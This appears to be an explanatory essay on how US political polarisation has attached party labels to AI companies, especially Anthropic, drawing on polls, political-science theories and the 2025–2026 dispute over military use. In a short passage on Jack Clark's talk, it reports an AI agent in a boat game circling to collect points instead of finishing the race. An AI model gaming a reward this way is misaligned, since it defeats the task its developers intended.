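# Political polarisation over AI companies and its effects on safety policy

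## What it means for an AI company to become partisan

In the United States, people have begun to sort AI companies by political party, as they had earlier sorted news channels and a few clothing brands. A dispute in early 2026 divided voters this way. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to exclude the company from the military's supply chain. In March, pollsters for Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described both positions to 1,541 registered voters, and found that 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth while 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic.

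The parties were closer on the limits themselves, at least on weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February survey for a technology think tank, found that 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, which is close to one of the two conditions Anthropic was defending. Some Trump voters gave Change Research a reason unrelated to party, which was that a firm that takes a defence contract shouldn't tell the military how to use what it bought. But a party cue probably also influenced answers, because the question named a member of a Republican cabinet. A party cue is a signal that a party or its leader supports or opposes something, which people use to form their own view. The cue can't have reached everyone, since 31% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in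 January that they had never heard of Hegseth.

Dislike of the other party can have a similar effect. Political scientists use the term affective polarisation for dislike of the other party's supporters and leaders, as distinct from disagreement about policy. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) measured people's feelings toward Republicans, and then toward Democrats, on a slider from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60, even if they have no firm opinion about weapons. Learning that the other side admires Anthropic may be enough to turn that person against the company.

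### The companies and the people

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for regulation more insistently than his rivals do. President Donald Trump called the firm a "Radical Left AI company" in February 2026, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, supports a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Hindustan Times credits Leading the Future with helping to weaken state AI laws. Anthropic backs Public First Action, a group co-founded by Brad Carson that campaigns for AI regulation.

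Elon Musk owns the social network X and runs xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and which some news reports now call SpaceXAI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and offers an assistant, Meta AI. Sundar Pichai runs Google, which makes the Gemini models. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the industry depends on. *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, a column in The Business Times, contrasts Huang with Amodei by recalling that Huang once put Trump on speakerphone at a conference as if he were an old friend.

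Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, helped lead the failed contract talks with Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar" and later a Trump adviser on AI, has criticised Anthropic since at least May 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that takes his side, collects quotations of his criticism.

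Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has at times been friendlier to Anthropic, declaring it "back on the right side" on 2 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). Three weeks later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". The company's partisan label is not yet settled, since officials can drop it and reapply it within a month.

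The Democratic governors Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York signed the main state laws on AI safety. Newsom also agreed a partnership to use Anthropic's AI in California's government. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported the partnership in June, while the Trump administration was still scrutinising the company.

### Unpopular, salient, disliked by one party, or a party marker

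It is easy to run these four conditions together, and a company can meet one without meeting the others.

Unpopularity is the simplest to test. A company is unpopular if its net rating, the favourable share of all respondents minus the unfavourable share, is below zero. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,566 registered voters in which Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI were all unpopular, with net ratings between −20 and −42. Amodei, who is in the fiercest party fight of the three executives cited here, was the least disliked at −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg. The levels deserve some suspicion, though, and comparisons within one survey are safer than any single number. A score of −66 means that at most 17% of voters like Zuckerberg, yet 34% of respondents liked him in a January survey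 by Morning Consult for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.

Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue, or here to a company, regardless of which side people take. A minimal test is whether people have heard of the company. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026), Alvarez, Clark and Halsey showed 2,187 registered voters a list of company names in March. At least 92% knew Meta, 74% OpenAI, 47% Anthropic and 15% xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up, so few people were ticking boxes at random. Recognition depends heavily on which name people see. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of adults had heard of xAI's Grok, the same share as for Claude, but the answer option for Grok also included Musk's name.

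Fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic that month, so many of those who picked a side in the poll about Hegseth must have been reacting to the description they were given. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of the company.

Pollsters who want to find out whether one party dislikes a company start with the partisan gap, which is a measure's value among Republicans minus its value among Democrats, in percentage points. The sign shows which party has the higher value. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows the sign reversing on AI in general. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of +13. By June 2026, the shares were 49% and 56%, a gap of −7.

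The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking, provides the best data over time on individual companies. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, while Anthropic's gap was 1 point. Meta's and X's gaps were widening. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) gives an average gap of 2.3 points among the ten best-rated companies. In 2024, the average across the ranking was 8.9 points and the Trump Organization's gap was 51.6, according to Axios' *More companies viewed as liberal as public sentiment shifts* (2024). The change in OpenAI's gap is therefore real, but the gap is still modest. A gap also does not prove that either party dislikes a company, since it can open because one party has come to like the company more. A strict test would require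 a company's net rating to be below zero in one party and above zero in the other.

Anthropic's partisan gap was 1 point in the Harris survey but −64 in the March poll, where 14% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats sided with the company. The two surveys asked different questions. Harris had people rate companies they already knew on seven dimensions of reputation. Its interviews ran from 13 February to 3 March (Axios, 2026), so most of them came before the dispute peaked. Change Research, which ran the March poll, asked people to choose between the company and a cabinet secretary. Someone could think Anthropic a decent business and still back Hegseth against it.

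A partisan identity marker is a person, brand or opinion that people take as a sign of which party someone belongs to. Nike is the standard example. Colin Kaepernick, an American football player, had led protests during the national anthem. Barack Obama and other Democrats had supported him, and Trump had attacked the protests. When Nike put Kaepernick in an advertising campaign in 2018, the response split by party. *Evidence of Conflict Extension in Partisans’ Evaluations of People and Inanimate Objects* attributes the split to politicians' earlier statements, which had linked Kaepernick to the Democrats, and suggests that the advertisement may have linked Nike's shoes to them too.

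An AI company is partisan if opinion of it follows opinion of a party or political figure, whatever its product is like. xAI comes closest, through its owner, Elon Musk, even though its name is the least known of the four companies. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), which recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults, opinions of Grok depended less on the chatbot than on how respondents already felt about Musk. However, disgust at sexualised images from Grok crossed the usual dividing lines.

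Anthropic is harder to classify. Slingshot's researchers heard praise for its refusal "across party lines", but the three admirers they quote are all Democrats. Anthropic has also tried to look neutral. In November 2025 it published a test of its model's political balance, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’* (2025). Ratings of OpenAI and Meta differ by party, but this is weaker evidence of partisanship than opinions that follow a politician's. Most respondents knew too little to tell AI companies apart, so none of these firms is a partisan marker for the general public.

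### What safety policy consists of

Safety policy here means laws, government rules and company commitments intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Party conflict may not affect them all in the same way.

State laws are the most concrete measures. California's requires AI firms to report safety incidents within 15 days or face penalties of up to $1m, and New York's requires faster disclosure and has larger fines. Federal bills would go further. Hindustan Times describes one in the House that would require outside evaluators and let the Commerce Department suspend models posing an imminent "catastrophic" risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or at least $1bn in damage. The toughest Senate bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would force developers to submit models for government testing. A federal law could also override state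 laws, which is known as preemption. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 would avoid this by setting federal minimum rules that states could go beyond.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and responding if they become dangerous. Nobody outside the company has to approve it, and the company can rewrite it. A company's commitments can also be weaker than the laws its leaders want. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve its successors, while Anthropic intends to try out a wait of 14 days.

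The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is something between a framework and a law. No court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that signatories are to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies later agreed for several of these steps.

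The Pentagon demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's AI model, meaning anything the law allows. Anthropic asked for two exceptions in the form of contract restrictions, which are limits that a supplier writes into a sale. Hegseth then gave the company a deadline to yield or lose a contract worth up to $200m. This was jawboning, which means pressuring a private company through officials' statements or threats instead of formal rules. The government later took formal action by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) traces how courts later blocked one such designation and upheld another.

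Critics of Anthropic have an argument that applies to most of this list. Sacks accuses the company of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit, often by burdening smaller rivals. In August 2026 he compared its plan for testing models before release to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Anthropic can answer that its proposals would bind Anthropic too, and that voluntary promises fail as soon as one company breaks them. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a cost that a large company can absorb may still keep a small one out. Whether a rule does this depends on its details, especially which companies it covers.

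### From 2023 to December 2026

Federal AI policy was already changing with the party in the White House. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. Most of the events involving particular companies came later.

| Date | Event | Source |
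|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Republicans are more worried about AI than Democrats | Pew Research Center |
| 2024 | The parties rate OpenAI within a point of each other | Axios |
| May 2025 | Sacks says there is "an agenda" behind Anthropic's warnings | Freedom Bunker |
| July 2025 | Anthropic and three other firms sign Defense Department contracts | Harris and Cho |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs California's AI safety law | Hindustan Times |
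| October 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture | Freedom Bunker |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs New York's law | Hindustan Times |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Harris and Cho |
| 28 February 2026 | Claude passes ChatGPT in US app downloads | Axios |
| March 2026 | Anthropic sues over its designation as a supply chain risk | Change Research |
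| 12–30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department imposes, then lifts, export controls on two Claude models | Harris and Cho |
| 2 September 2026 | Lutnick declares Anthropic "back on the right side" | Curi |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for regulation and a slower pace, and Trump dismisses AI fears as "a hoax" | The Straits Times |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump unveils the accord with six companies | Basu |
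| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections take place after campaigns in which AI featured heavily | Hindustan Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public | The Business Times |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei proposes mandatory testing | InfoCom |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and signatories set dates for carrying out the accord | CNA |

### Three questions, mostly about one country

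What officials say about a company is the obvious possible cause of its becoming associated with a party, but its owner's politics, its own lobbying and its customers' tastes could each have the same effect. In Anthropic's case, several of these factors contributed at the same time.

A company that officials attack may lose government business but gain users. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on a Friday and had the most downloaded app in the United States the next day, though one weekend of downloads is weak evidence about revenue. A rival that wins the government's business may lose some public goodwill.

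The conflict over AI companies might not change safety policy. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal safety review for advanced models, so voters were not divided by party over that rule at the time. But politicians may behave differently from voters, and a rule that the public knows as Anthropic's idea may get less support from Republicans than the same rule would if it were not associated with any company.

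Nearly all the evidence on these questions is American. The six companies that signed the accord are American, and the US government is their customer, their regulator and, in Anthropic's case, their opponent in court. A partisan gap is also easier to measure where there are two large parties, because researchers can subtract one party's figure from the other's. In a country with five parties in parliament, they would first have to decide which to compare. Findings from the United States may therefore apply less well to places where no party leader has taken a side on any AI company.

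## What theories of party conflict predict

When a party leader takes a side on a company, voters' reactions depend on whether they hear about it, whom they trust and what they already think. Political scientists have theories about each of these factors, developed by studying wars, price controls and climate change. Applying them to Anthropic or OpenAI requires some extrapolation, but they are specific enough to yield testable predictions.

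### How a leader's message becomes an opinion

The usual starting point is John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, people don't carry around a finished opinion on every issue for pollsters to read off. They receive political messages, accept some of them, and sample from what they have accepted when somebody asks for their view. Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the four axioms of the model. In plainer words, they are:

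1. Reception: the more closely people follow an issue, the more political messages about it they hear and understand.
2. Resistance: people tend to reject messages that conflict with their existing loyalties and values, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
3. Accessibility: whatever people have thought about recently comes to mind fastest.
4. Response: people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever comes to mind.

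An example with invented numbers shows how this can open a partisan gap. Suppose a Republican voter remembers three arguments for mandatory safety tests on AI models and one against. Counting each argument as +1 or −1, the average is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, so the voter tells a pollster "yes". Trump's allies then attack the tests as Anthropic's scheme. The voter hears three of these attacks and, trusting Trump, accepts them all. The average falls to (3 − 4)/7, or about −0.14, and the voter now answers "no", despite not having forgotten any of the earlier arguments.

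A well-informed Democrat who started with the same four arguments would recognise where the attacks came from, reject them and stay at +0.5. A Democrat who half-heard one attack on the radio and never learned who made it might accept it and fall to (3 − 2)/5 = +0.2. A Republican who ignores politics would hear nothing and stay at +0.5. The parties now differ, but only among people who were paying attention. *The RAS Model*, a paper that tests Zaller's model, describes the same pattern. When two competing messages are similarly visible, the model predicts that opinion will divide along party lines, most of all among the best informed.

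The result is different when only one message is circulating. In late summer 1971 Richard Nixon, a Republican president, announced on television wage and price controls that his administration had until then opposed in practice. Commentators of all political persuasions approved. Zaller (1992, chapter "The mainstream and polarization effects") reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists had mostly favoured controls already and hardly moved, while support among the public as a whole rose by about 10 points in the following weeks.

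A president who takes a side can also bring the parties together if he moves towards a position the other party already holds. This matters for AI because Trump's accord of September 2026 commits six companies to using outside auditors. If Zaller's model is right, Republicans who follow the news should have become more supportive of outside audits after Trump endorsed them, at least where no other prominent Republican was attacking the idea.

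Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, uses the Vietnam War to argue that attentive partisans' positions depend on the messages they hear, and not just on thinking harder about their values. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. It is hard to see why private reflection would move the two groups in opposite directions, but differences in what they heard could, because the strong pro-war message reached both groups and the newer antiwar message reached mainly people who followed politics closely. Zaller also cites a reversal in concern about the federal budget deficit, which was largest among the best informed. Democrats were more likely to call the deficit an important problem in 2007, under a Republican president, and Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, under a Democratic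 one.

Zaller's book described experts as the source of new policy ideas, which party leaders then passed on to the public. Twenty years later, he withdrew some of its argument, and he now thinks interest groups and activists matter more. They join the coalitions that choose a party's candidates and push the party to adopt their cause, as feminists did among Democrats and religious conservatives among Republicans on abortion. If a party takes up AI safety in this way, agreement among AI researchers will matter less than which party's nominations the groups on each side can influence.

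Zaller also conceded that politicians often follow the public, including opinions that polls don't yet show. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for the views voters will hold later, often at the next election, once a policy has had its effects and the opposition has attacked it. Zaller's example is John F. Kennedy, who doubted that the United States could stay in Vietnam but believed voters would remove him if he let it fall to communism. A senator today might likewise hesitate to vote against AI testing, whatever the party line, because that vote could look bad after a serious accident.

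### Do voters follow their leaders, or choose them?

Even a large partisan gap doesn't show whether voters followed their leaders. Republicans may dislike Anthropic because Trump attacked it, or Trump may have attacked it because it already stood for things that Republicans disliked. Panel surveys, which interview the same people before and after an event, can help distinguish these explanations.

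Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), compared citizens' views before and after campaigns, wars, disasters and economic swings. He found that people more often picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's position. When an issue became prominent, voters rarely moved towards the politician who already agreed with them, as they would if they chose politicians by their policies. If the same applies to AI, someone who voted for Trump in 2024 with no view on military uses of Claude would side with Hegseth in 2026, and few people with strong views on autonomous weapons would change their vote.

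In an earlier article, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, Lenz (2009) argued against researchers' long-held belief in priming, an effect in which news coverage makes people give an issue more weight when they judge politicians. Lenz reanalysed four supposed cases with panel data and concluded that people had mostly learned the candidates' positions and changed their own. *Issue Priming Revisited* (2017) replies that Lenz largely left out anyone who, in at least one interview, didn't report voting or planning to vote for a major party. These people are likely to have weak party ties, so an issue could move their votes most easily. The objection is serious for close elections, where such voters can decide the result.

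*Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (Tesler 2015) offers a way to reconcile the findings. When people have settled views on an issue, new attention to it gives those views more weight. On other issues, it leads them to change their views to fit older commitments such as party or religion. Opinion about AI companies seems clearly unsettled, since fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic in March 2026. Worry about AI in general may be more settled and harder for a party leader to change.

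Abortion shows how far voters can resist their party's position. Zaller cites work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels in which the correlation between abortion views and party rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Some people changed their views to match their party, but others changed parties to match their views, particularly women, who on average cared more about the issue. Nobody has yet shown that a large group of voters cares that much about AI safety.

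Lenz's evidence weakens the case that partisan opinion will determine AI law. Voters who adopted their party's position during a campaign did not then base their vote on it in that election. Zaller writes that "they parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He adds that the evidence comes from a few cases over short periods, and that people may take their party's views more to heart over time. But if the finding holds for AI, a Republican legislator who backs a safety rule has less to fear from ordinary Republican voters than a poll would suggest, and the danger would come from activists, donors and the president.

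### What a president's involvement does to Congress

Members of Congress can disagree over a bill for reasons that have little to do with its content. Frances Lee's *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) starts from the fact that the president is the most visible leader of a party. The president's party tends to benefit when a presidential initiative succeeds, while the opposing party gains little from helping and may suffer for it. A Democrat who likes AI audits therefore has some reason to oppose a Trump bill requiring them, and a Republican who dislikes audits has some reason to support it.

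This is difficult to test because presidents often champion issues on which the parties disagree anyway. A wide split over a president's tax bill could reflect disagreement about tax rather than about the president. In a study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, Lee controlled for the subject of each vote, in effect comparing tax votes with other tax votes, and analysed votes on ideologically divisive issues separately. The parties were still systematically farther apart on items from the president's agenda. An appendix to Lee's book *Beyond Ideology* (2009) discusses the remaining concern that presidents may be more likely to take up an issue because the parties are already polarised over it.

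Her reasoning is especially relevant to AI testing because the left and right have no long-standing quarrel over it. Republicans and Democrats have argued about taxes for generations, so a president's intervention adds little to what everyone already knows about their positions. When neither party has a settled position, members may learn which side their party is on mainly from the president's intervention.

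Travis Baker's *Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support* (LSE, 2016) estimates the size of the effect from more than 6,000 votes between 1971 and 2010. Baker used State of the Union speeches to identify each president's priorities. He then compared members of the two parties who had otherwise identical voting records, which removes much of the difference in ideology. He found that opposition members were about 6 percent less likely to support the president's priorities. If that means percentage points, it comes to about 13 votes among 215 opposition members of the House, which is enough to defeat a close bill but far short of a party-line vote. The gap between the parties also widened as presidents put more emphasis on an issue.

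These results concern bills and priorities that a president is promoting. Trump's attack on Anthropic in February 2026 was instead an order to federal agencies, accompanied by public insults, and Congress didn't have to vote on it. Lee's logic applies to a safety bill only if members come to see the bill as a victory or a defeat for Trump.

Split votes also don't necessarily mean partisan laws. The University of Maryland's *UMD-Led Study Finds Congressional Lawmaking Remains Largely Bipartisan* reports that James Curry and Lee looked at the votes that produced new laws from 1985 to 2016 and found that laws were as bipartisan as ever. One explanation is that bills without support from both parties tend to die. Party conflict over AI might then keep safety bills from reaching a vote, and anyone who counted only recorded votes would miss it.

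### Climate change as a historical test

Researchers have decades of data on how climate change, which began as a scientific warning, became a partisan issue. They have no such record for the AI dispute. Republicans have grown much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. A common explanation is that companies and conservative organisations spread doubt. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that messages from Democratic politicians also contributed, because Republicans reacted against them.

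They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They then used automated text analysis to track possible causes in news coverage, including statements by each party's politicians. Messages from party politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. The order of events supports their reading. According to Big Think, Republican scepticism rose after Democratic messages in favour of climate science increased, while changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages.

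The order of events alone can't show that Democratic speeches caused Republican alarm. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of floor speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, shows that politicians' attention to climate change responded to news stories and outside events. An event such as a treaty negotiation could therefore prompt Democratic speeches at once and alarm Republicans a few months later. To address this, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, some of whom read about the scientific consensus alongside a cue from a Democrat and others alongside one from a Republican. The results pointed the same way as the polls. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and may not have been typical of the country, but random assignment makes an outside event an unlikely explanation.

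Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both climate change and evolution. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no bearing on their views of evolution. This difference suggests that distrust of science alone doesn't explain their climate scepticism. Tesler also found that public opinion on global warming varied with how common ideological cues were, both over time and between countries.

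The Breakthrough Institute concludes in an essay on climate politics that conservatives heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians whose values they opposed, and that politicians can repel their opponents' followers as well as attract their own. This suggests that Anthropic's political allies can damage it as much as its opponents can. Newsom's partnership with the company and praise from other Democrats might put Republicans off it, even those who missed Trump's attack. That attack could likewise make Democrats view the company more favourably.

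However, the parallel with AI has a weak point. Republican voters can hear warnings about AI from their own side, since Hawley co-wrote the toughest Senate bill on testing. In 2023 they were also more worried about AI than Democrats were. Republicans who hear both Hawley and Trump get mixed messages from people they trust. On Zaller's model, this should slow the growth of a partisan gap over safety rules. It gives Anthropic itself less protection, because a Republican can support testing without liking the company that asks for it.

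### A controversy that did not divide the parties

Congress forced the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2024. The Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan* recounts that the measure passed with wide agreement between the parties, alongside military aid to Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan, despite public resistance within each party. Some members may have cared more about the aid than the app, so the vote is an imperfect measure of their views on TikTok. But it shows that a company can be at the centre of a national argument without being aligned with either party.

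The difference was that the disagreement lay within both parties instead of between them, so being a Republican or a Democrat gave voters little guidance. The subject was also foreign policy, which gives the leaders of both parties a shared opponent. This can produce agreement even when their motives differ, as it did over Vietnam. Zaller describes Lyndon Johnson as afraid that Republicans would punish him for losing Vietnam, while Republicans were committed to stopping communism. In 1964 the Senate authorised force by 88 votes to 2 and the House did so unanimously. The public heard the same message from both parties and divided only after an antiwar message emerged.

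Anthropic is an American company whose main opponent has been the president and whose allies have included Democratic governors, so each party's voters have a leader to follow. A rule to keep foreign governments from stealing AI models might win support from both parties, as the TikTok law did, particularly if no company's name became attached to it.

### Four predictions that could fail

Theories of party conflict predict that views of AI companies will diverge by party after leaders take sides, and will diverge most among people who follow politics. To test this, pollsters need to ask the same question repeatedly without naming a politician. Anthropic's partisan gap of 1 point in the 2026 Harris survey is a useful baseline because most of the interviews took place before the dispute peaked. The prediction fails if later editions show a similar gap, or if the gap grows just as much among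 people who have heard nothing about the dispute. Even if the prediction holds, the cause would still be uncertain, so randomised tests of party cues are also needed.

These theories predict that voters' views of safety rules will follow their views of the companies. Dislike of a company can spread to a rule only if voters connect the two. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, nearly four months after Trump's order, Republicans and Democrats still supported a safety review almost equally. This is early evidence against the prediction, but it may also mean that few people had made the connection. The prediction has the best chance of holding among Republicans who know that Anthropic wants such rules, so they are the better test. If they support testing as much as other Republicans do, the prediction has failed for that group.

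In Congress, votes on AI safety should split by party once the president takes a side. A fair test would compare similar bills from before and after he did so, including bills that never got a vote. It would also have to establish which side Trump is on. He dismissed fears about AI as a hoax in September 2026 and unveiled his accord with six companies later that month. Researchers should classify his position on each bill before they look at the votes, since otherwise they could fit almost any result to the theory. Many Republican votes for a bill he clearly opposed would count against it. The theory applies less to state legislators, whom Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied, because they don't vote on the president's agenda.

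One prediction is that companies under attack will fall silent or retreat. This is the least secure of the four predictions, because Zaller, Lenz and Lee all studied voters and politicians rather than companies. It assumes that a company that depends on government contracts, permits or goodwill loses something each time it provokes officials and gains little by speaking up about safety. But an attack can also bring a company customers and allies in the other party, which makes defiance less damaging. Amodei's public calls for regulation in September and November 2026 count against the prediction that Anthropic would go quiet. Whether Anthropic softened its own commitments, and whether its rivals stayed quiet after seeing what happened, are separate questions.

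### The rival prediction: open conflict helps regulation

Two other ideas in political science suggest that a public fight could be good for safety law. E. E. Schattschneider described how conflicts widen to include people who were not originally part of them, and Pepper Culpepper argued that business has more power over policy when the public is paying little attention. For AI, the argument would be that while testing rules are an obscure technical subject, the people who follow them are mostly those with money at stake, and a legislator can side with the industry without political risk. A fight between a president and a well-known company would put the subject on the evening news. More voters would then form a view, and if most of them favoured testing, siding with the industry would become risky.

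Both accounts predict that voters will pay more attention to the issue, so a burst of news coverage wouldn't show which is right. They differ on what the newly attentive voters will think. The rival prediction holds only if majorities in both parties keep supporting the rules as they learn more about the dispute. Zaller's model implies that the people who learn most will be the first to divide along party lines. Latent opinion lends the rival prediction some support, because politicians who expect an AI accident may act on what voters would think afterwards, whatever the polls show now.

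The industry is also divided over regulation. Anthropic wants testing rules, while the backers of Leading the Future have fought state laws. A wider conflict may therefore set one group of companies, supported by one party's voters, against another, rather than simply setting the public against business.

The two accounts could also both be right in different places. In a state that one party controls, a safety bill can pass with that party's votes alone, and a fight with Trump might make Democratic legislators more eager to pass it. In Congress, where a bill usually needs support from both parties, the same fight could stop it from passing. Newsom and Hochul both signed their states' laws in 2025, so Trump's order of February 2026 can't have helped either law pass. Only bills that legislators took up after that order can be used to test whether the dispute helped.

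## The public record: how companies acquired party labels

In 2018, three years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei called Trump a "serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law" in a Facebook post that has since been deleted. Fox News described the post in an article on the company's Democratic ties. Before the 2024 election, Amodei endorsed Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". The Wall Street Journal reported that remark in a September 2025 profile, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*.

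The Facebook posts leave little doubt about Amodei's politics. They do less to explain how the government treated his company, because the Trump administration did business with Anthropic after he wrote them. The Pentagon signed its contract with the company in July 2025, and Anthropic arranged to offer Claude across the federal government for $1. Officials may not have known about the posts at the time, but Amodei's donations to Democrats were already in federal records.

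### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

The attack that drew most attention in 2025 was about regulation. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a talk in Berkeley and published it on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark argued, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He cited tests in which one of Anthropic's own models sometimes acted as though it knew what it was, and a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an AI steering a boat in a video game drove in circles collecting points, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, and never finished the race.

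His policy requests were milder. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could interpret as a plan to take advantage of a crisis.

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, answered the next day on X. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found this "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder,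 then defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman is one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, so his support may have confirmed some Republicans' suspicions.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) tried to shed the label in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval, recalled that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and said it had hired both Republicans and Democrats. 404 Media reported that Sacks had also accused the company of promoting "woke AI". Amodei replied that the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its major competitors.

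The hiring record supports Amodei up to a point. Fox News found former aides to Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Senator Chuck Schumer among Anthropic's policy and communications staff, including a head of public policy who had posted "#DumpTrump" in 2020. It also found several former Republican aides, a former Republican senator on an advisory council, and Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first term, on the board. Anthropic's spending on lobbyists reached $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025 and went to Republicans as well as Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The company would have had little reason to spend money on both if it wanted to belong to one party.

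### The regulatory capture charge, premise by premise

Sacks's accusation is an argument with four premises, and someone can accept one and reject the next:

1. Anthropic works to bring about AI regulation.
2. It wins support for regulation by exaggerating the dangers.
3. The regulation would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic.
4. Anthropic wants the regulation because of that advantage.

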